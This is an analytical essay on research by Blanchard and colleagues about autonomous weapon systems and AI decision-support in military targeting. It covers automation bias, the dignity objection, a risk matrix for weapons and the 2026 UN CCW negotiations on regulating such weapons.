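In June 2025, Blanchard and Bruun compared AI-enabled decision support systems (AI-DSS) with autonomous weapon systems (AWS). They divide military targeting into setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. AWS operate only during the attack, while AI-DSS can contribute at every stage, although their use in setting goals is still mostly aspirational. For example, an AI-DSS might nominate a person as a target because their daily habits resemble those of known suspects. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone data to alert operators when a chosen target reaches a given location.

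In their terms, an AWS executes a targeting decision, while an AI-DSS informs one. The risk of harm is therefore direct with an AWS and indirect with an AI-DSS. An AWS that mistakes a bus for a tank will attack the bus unless something prevents it. If an AI-DSS makes the same mistake, it causes harm only if someone believes the output and acts on it.

This affects which safeguards are useful. Armies can limit an AWS's targets, range and flight time, and may be able to include an emergency stop. With an AI-DSS, the main question is whether users can challenge, correct or ignore its output.

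Automation bias makes this less likely. An analyst who has seen the software get 50 targets right may check the next one less carefully. Speed makes the problem worse. Two analysts who each work eight hours a day have just under ten minutes per target if the software suggests 100 a day, and less than a minute if it suggests 1,000. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an AI-DSS can then become a de facto AWS, with a person approving whatever it recommends. They rely on other researchers' work on automation bias rather than their own measurements, so their report cannot show how often this happens in war.

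Others are more critical of decision support. Marta Bo and the lawyer Jessica Dorsey studied Israel's reported use of these systems since October 2023. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), Dorsey and Bo argue that such tools do more than assist people and can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) adds that an army cannot excuse a failure to take precautions by citing a time shortage it deliberately created. Woodcock and Dorsey's *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 157 people in February 2026, and that the role of AI targeting software in the strike remains in dispute.

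Blanchard and Bruun propose human agency as a baseline for AI-DSS too, but they still define it as the ability to foresee and control a *weapon's* behaviour and effects. This definition fits awkwardly, because an officer who approves a strike on the wrong house may be able to predict and control the bomb but unable to judge whether the house is the right target. Blanchard and Bruun recognise the problem when they ask how far people may rely on AI in legal assessments. The definition should therefore also require that users be able to question and reject the advice.

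### Are the categories too coarse?

The American Patriot air-defence system fits both categories. In manual mode, a person decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, while in auto-fire mode the system engages it without further input. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that policymakers should pay attention to how an army configures a system, which weapons it connects to and who must authorise an attack. An AI-DSS that can aim a gun automatically gives people less opportunity to reconsider than one that produces a list for analysts to discuss.

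Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue for still finer distinctions, such as between AI-DSS that process intelligence and those that nominate targets. Software that summarises intercepted Russian radio traffic might misunderstand a local dialect and so contribute to a wrongful strike. But a system like Israel's Lavender lets people hand over much more of the decision about whom to kill.

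They also describe Ukrainian drones with "last mile" autonomy, which can complete an attack if they lose contact with the operator. Such a drone may be under remote control for most of its flight and become autonomous only at the end. Blanchard and Bruun's approach can accommodate this, since they accept that a system's category depends on its use. But a Patriot crew chooses the system's mode, whereas a drone may become autonomous because of enemy jamming, without its pilot choosing that. Rules for AWS would therefore have to apply to the pilot at launch, when nobody knows whether the connection will last.

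Lundgren and Wood would start with a broad definition of AWS and add details for each purpose, such as whether a weapon targets people. They criticise a 2022 definition by Blanchard and the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, which describes an AWS as able to change its own internal states and possibly also the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood argue that no such weapon could lawfully be used, so the definition settles the debate in advance. They overstate the problem, because the definition makes the ability to change rules optional, and a weapon arguably changes its internal state merely by switching from searching to attacking.

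The critics are right that calling a system an AWS or an AI-DSS reveals little about what could go wrong with it. But diplomats need categories broad enough to negotiate over, and finer ones would overlap too. The distinction between executing and informing is most useful for asking, about each use, what else has to happen before a software error hurts someone. An error in an unsupervised AWS may do so with no further step, while an error in a target list may need only one click from a hurried analyst.

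### Three options for states

States could add AI-DSS to the existing talks on AWS, where diplomats have spent a decade discussing how people and machines share targeting decisions. But those talks have mostly treated AWS without regard to the underlying technology, since even a landmine can count as an AWS without containing any AI. Delegates might therefore overlook problems specific to AI, or miss lessons from its regulation in healthcare and policing.

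AI-DSS also have so many uses that they would be difficult to cover in the AWS talks. According to *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, they can help with nearly any decision process that involves large amounts of varied data. The talks would have to either cover only the systems closest to weapons or take on so many others that the discussion became superficial.

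A separate process for AI-DSS could address these issues, including the surveillance and data collection that many of these systems depend on. But it would need more time, money and expertise, and could produce rules that contradict those for AWS. A Patriot crew might then have to follow one set of rules in manual mode and an incompatible set in auto-fire mode.

The remaining option is to take no specific approach and rely on broader agreements about military AI. This is flexible, but the results would probably be too general to reduce the particular risks of AI-DSS.

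Blanchard and Bruun think the evidence could justify any of these options and that the choice will depend on what states are willing to support. But their first recommendation is to consider a dedicated process. The dialogues on military AI planned for 2027 and 2028 could provide one if states put AI-DSS on the agenda by name.

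## Ethics, acceptable risk and the route to international rules

The experts who assessed Bruun's hypothetical weapons often mentioned ethical concerns but rarely explained them. Diplomats have also struggled to explain such concerns for more than a decade, although these concerns helped start their talks. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the possibility that autonomous weapons should not have the power to decide who lives and dies even if they could meet every legal requirement. Governments approved the first international meeting on the subject within six months. In *The road less travelled* (2024), Blanchard tries to explain why the ethical debate has made so little progress since then.

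### How ethics got stuck

Part of the explanation is that there is little precedent in arms control for treating ethics as a subject of its own. Moral concern has often led states to consider new rules, but once formal talks begin, diplomats usually turn it into a legal question, such as whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, or a security question, such as whether it will spread. The ethical concerns about AWS remained separate, and diplomats had no model for negotiating over them.

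The choice of forum made ethics harder to discuss. The CCW is a treaty about IHL, and its member states told the Geneva expert group to draw on legal, military and technological expertise but left out ethics. Delegates who wanted to discuss ethics therefore raised it under the phrase "meaningful human control", which also appealed to lawyers. When the phrase fell out of favour, they lost their main way of raising the subject. The group's 2019 guiding principles mention ethics in the preamble but in none of the 11 principles.

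Blanchard also blames a misunderstanding of ethics, which he describes as an open inquiry into what people ought to do and how they can justify it. Delegates have little time to deliberate, so they sometimes treat ethics as a fixed list of rules that competes with the law. A government that already considers IHL sufficient will see such a list as a source of extra obligations.

If this is right, moving the talks to New York would not be enough, because delegates there would still disagree about what ethics is for. Blanchard wants them to use it to find gaps in the law and to work out what vague legal terms should require. For example, the law requires commanders to take "feasible" precautions. Lawyers can't say what is feasible without some view of how much extra danger soldiers should accept to spare civilians.

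Ethics could also reveal hidden assumptions. Delegates in Geneva increasingly treat regulation as risk management, which assumes that states will use the weapons and can improve them. Blanchard wants states to ask whether they have agreed to those assumptions.

The point about the mandate is the best supported, since anyone can check what states told the group to do. But Blanchard does not say what delegates would conclude from a deeper ethical debate, so the value of the proposal depends on whether ethical argument can settle anything that legal argument cannot. The dignity objection to AWS is a good test of this.

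### A person as a set of data points

Beta-100, the hypothetical weapon from Bruun's workshop, attacks a soldier because sensor readings match its target profile. Critics object that this reduces a person to data points and violates human dignity. They argue, roughly, that killing in war is tolerable only if someone recognises that a human life is at stake and could decide to spare it. Software cannot recognise this, and the person who activated the weapon does not know whom it will kill. On this view, the killing would be wrong even if the soldier is a lawful target and no civilian is harmed.

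People who judge weapons by their results reply that the soldier dies either way. If an AWS killed fewer civilians than artillery, banning it to protect dignity would lead to more civilian deaths.

People who would keep to IHL reply instead that the law allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers who are neither wounded nor surrendering, without having to consider each one as an individual. They say lawyers can already use IHL to object to a weapon that cannot recognise surrender, and they see no further problem with one that can.

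Artillery is the hardest case for the critics. A gunner who shells a trench may not see the people in it either, so critics have to explain why shelling them is more respectful. Their best answer is probably that the gunner chooses this trench at this moment and has some idea who is there. But that depends on what users know and how long the weapon searches, so a flight limit of a few minutes might meet their objection. The argument from results is also incomplete without evidence that AWS do less harm. Even with that evidence, dignity might be the deciding consideration between two weapons that would kill the same number of civilians.

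The dignity objection adds something to the law. IHL gives states little reason to distinguish between a reliable anti-tank weapon and an equally reliable one that targets people, but concern for dignity gives them a reason to ban only the second. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) likewise treats ethical concerns, as well as legal compliance, as a reason for human control.

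### Risk factors from climate science

Despite these doubts about risk management, Blanchard has also helped design a method for it. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he, Novelli and colleagues adapt a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. They start from an ICRC proposal to ban AWS whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Predictability comes in degrees, so states need a way to decide how much is sufficient. States also need to consider predictability alongside other factors, since an unpredictable weapon that could hardly hurt anyone might be acceptable.

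The framework has four main factors. Hazard is the source of possible harm, such as a large warhead or software that misidentifies targets. Exposure covers the people and things within its reach. Vulnerability is whatever makes them easier to harm, such as having no warning or being unable to afford to leave. Response covers measures that reduce the risk, from remote deactivation to outside audits. These factors can make each other worse. For example, jamming could cut the link between a weapon and its operator, who then could not stop the weapon after it mistook a bus for a tank.

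Other risks come from outside the weapon and its surroundings. Political pressure might lead an army to deploy a weapon before it has finished testing it, or armies in a coalition might follow different rules. Strict rules can also create risk if they stop an army from using a weapon that would have spared civilians. Including this possibility allows for the argument of people who judge weapons by their results.

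Analysts then estimate how severe a harm would be and how likely it is, and look up the combination in a matrix:

| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
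| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

In an illustrative example with invented numbers, an army wants to send a tank-hunting drone over ten kilometres of road for an hour. The hazards are its warhead and software that sometimes confuses lorries with tanks. Bus passengers and farm workers use the road, and nobody can warn them. The planners estimate a 30 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle on each mission and call the harm serious, so the risk is high. They then limit the drone to two kilometres of road at night, which they think reduces the chance to 10 per cent and makes the risk negligible.

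Blanchard and colleagues would also ask how good the evidence for the 10 per cent figure is. If the figure comes from tests in the desert, the planners should count their knowledge as weak, and might have to treat the risk as high again, like a well-supported estimate of 20 to 40 per cent.

But even with good evidence, few people would call a one-in-ten chance of hitting a civilian vehicle negligible. Also, if each mission carries an independent 10 per cent risk, ten missions together carry a 65 per cent risk of at least one such strike, which the matrix rates as extreme. The matrix therefore needs finer divisions below 20 per cent, and its users must say whether they are rating a mission or a whole campaign. Blanchard and colleagues present it only as a starting point and acknowledge that specialists have criticised such matrices.

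### Who decides what is tolerable

What states should accept depends on both the risk rating and what the authors call risk appetite, the amount of risk a community will take in pursuit of its goals. By combining the two, states could class a weapon in a particular setting as broadly acceptable, acceptable under some conditions or unacceptable. The resulting rules could range from a voluntary code to a complete ban.

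Blanchard and colleagues want a legitimate forum with many kinds of participants to set these thresholds. They count armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations among those with a stake. To identify shared values, participants could draw on IHL and on just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when and how people may fight. They could then weigh those values against military interests with a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

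W = (I × Wx) ÷ (C × Wy)

I is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and C is how important a competing aim, such as national security, is in the situation. Wx and Wy are the general weights the community gives to the principle and the aim. Suppose the weights are equal, the interference scores 4 and the military aim scores 2. The result is 2, which favours protecting distinction. If the scores were reversed, the result would be 0.5, which favours using the weapon. The authors give no real scores because people could see them as arbitrary.

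Anyone who accepts the dignity objection will reject this exercise, because no military benefit could make up for that wrong. The authors concede that some values can't be measured on a common scale, and say that the concrete circumstances should count for more in those cases. They also say that people can weigh principles without numbers, and that a principle remains valid even when other considerations outweigh it.

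This is only a partial answer. If attacking people by target profile violates their dignity, every such attack is certain to do so. The violation therefore always belongs in the matrix's right-hand column, where ratings run from negligible to extreme depending on severity. Analysts would have to settle the moral question before they could fill in the matrix. States that accept the objection would do better to ban such attacks and use the method for other weapons.

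The authors also admit that it is harder to define a community for the whole world than for one country. A government that expects to launch these weapons and a village that expects them overhead will not tolerate the same risk. IHL offers some common ground, but states disagree about what it requires, so the forum would face the same dispute as the talks in Geneva. The list of risk factors is probably more useful than the ratings. Two governments that disagree about a weapon could use the list to find out whether their disagreement is about the software, the people nearby or the value of the target.

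### Why a decade of talks produced so little

Any such forum can work only if governments want an agreement. In *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) used confidential interviews with officials from all the UN's regional groups and with non-governmental organisations to examine what governments want. They start from the concern that AWS cast doubt on whether states are able and willing to govern the means of violence together, and cite the February 2025 SIPRI backgrounder on dilemmas in the debate.

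They attribute the slow progress to states' difficulty in conceptualising their concerns, the limits of the available negotiating processes and a loss of trust. Timing has also been a problem. The AWS that existed in the early 2010s caused little public outrage, and many officials saw fully autonomous weapons as a matter for the future. Some interviewees now expect no progress until there is a high-profile disaster, as when Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 helped bring about the 2008 treaty banning them. Others worry that rules adopted too early would miss the most common uses.

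Worsening security has made governments less willing to accept limits that their adversaries might not. Six countries, including Finland, Poland and Ukraine, cited security concerns when they announced they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Differences within governments also matter. Interviewees said that foreign ministries tend to emphasise humanitarian risks more, while defence ministries focus more on military usefulness.

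Blanchard and Goussac conclude that states lack political will and leadership more than they lack common ground. Their main evidence is broad support for the CCW as a forum, which they take as a sign of agreement on IHL and the two-tiered approach. This evidence is weak, since a government may support the CCW because it can block an agreement there.

The "rolling text" is better evidence. The expert group's chair has used it since 2024 to collect provisionally agreed wording. In September 2025, 39 CCW members and three observers called it a sufficient basis for fulfilling the group's mandate, though those 39 are less than a third of the members. Blanchard and Goussac advise states that want an agreement to build on this text, whatever the forum.

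### Where to negotiate, and for what

The CCW has the most expertise, and the major military powers take part, but its consensus rule can lead to deadlock. The General Assembly has more members, can vote and can discuss human rights and the spread of weapons. But some officials think its votes give a false impression of global agreement. The UN Human Rights Council could examine human rights questions that fit poorly in the CCW. Outside the UN, supporters could set their own rules, as they did for mines and cluster munitions, but the states most likely to use AWS might not join. Most interviewees considered this route unlikely or undesirable until states had exhausted the UN options.

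States also have to choose what kind of agreement they want. Officials expect a binding treaty to have the greatest effect, but it would achieve less if the main military powers stayed out. A political declaration would be easier to agree but would probably be vague, and governments might treat it as the end of the process. A legal manual could explain how IHL applies without creating new law, but might mainly reflect the practice of richer countries. A standing group of experts could follow the technology and keep discussions going, but usually could not impose obligations.

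Interviewees disagreed about how much the support of major military powers should matter. Some considered it essential, while others did not want states with poor records on IHL to have so much influence over it. Past treaties provide some evidence for both views. Britain's support for the treaty banning cluster munitions helped persuade other states that owned them to join, while the mine treaty became easier to adopt after the United States withdrew its proposed changes.

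In the 2026 opinion article *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard criticises a "ban or bust" mentality that hides the options between a treaty and nothing. Blanchard urges states to be more open about their positions, but acknowledges that they might then discover either that they agree more than they thought or that they have even more to disagree about. Some people SIPRI interviewed would still reject an agreement they considered too modest. Blanchard and Goussac suggest that these interviewees may fear reluctant governments would use such an agreement to claim that they had done their part.

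Some measures do not need a treaty. Blanchard contributed to AutoPractices, which SIPRI describes as a bottom-up effort to govern military AI. The project used surveys, interviews and workshops to identify eight themes of good practice, such as training and preserving people's ability to intervene. These themes are the basis for a toolkit, and the project's effect will depend on whether armed forces choose to use it.

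REAIM, where Blanchard spoke in February 2026, also relies on voluntary action. Its organisers did not invite Russia in 2023 or 2024, and supporters of the 2024 outcome document committed mainly to further discussion. Blanchard and Goussac found that some officials were wary of developing norms outside the UN.

### Two more years in Geneva

The expert group's mandate was about to expire when the CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. According to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), states pledged further discussions to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether those rules would be legally binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules; the United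 States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it pessimistically. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

States chose to stay in the CCW, one of the options Blanchard and Goussac described, and postponed the choice between a treaty and something weaker. This suits governments that favour gradual progress and keeps the military powers in the talks. But states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible agreement, a word already in an earlier mandate, so a sceptic could call the decision an extension with a new deadline.

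The outcome also gives mixed support to Blanchard's argument that the choice between a treaty and nothing is a false one. States found a course between the two, but they were still most divided over whether the rules should be binding. There is no public evidence that SIPRI's work influenced the decision. States had an obvious reason to extend the talks anyway, because the mandate was about to expire and any member could block an alternative.

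Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to start a process outside the UN framework. If the talks fail in 2028, supporters of a treaty could argue that they have exhausted the UN options. Another extension would make that argument harder, because opponents could say that the Geneva talks were still under way.
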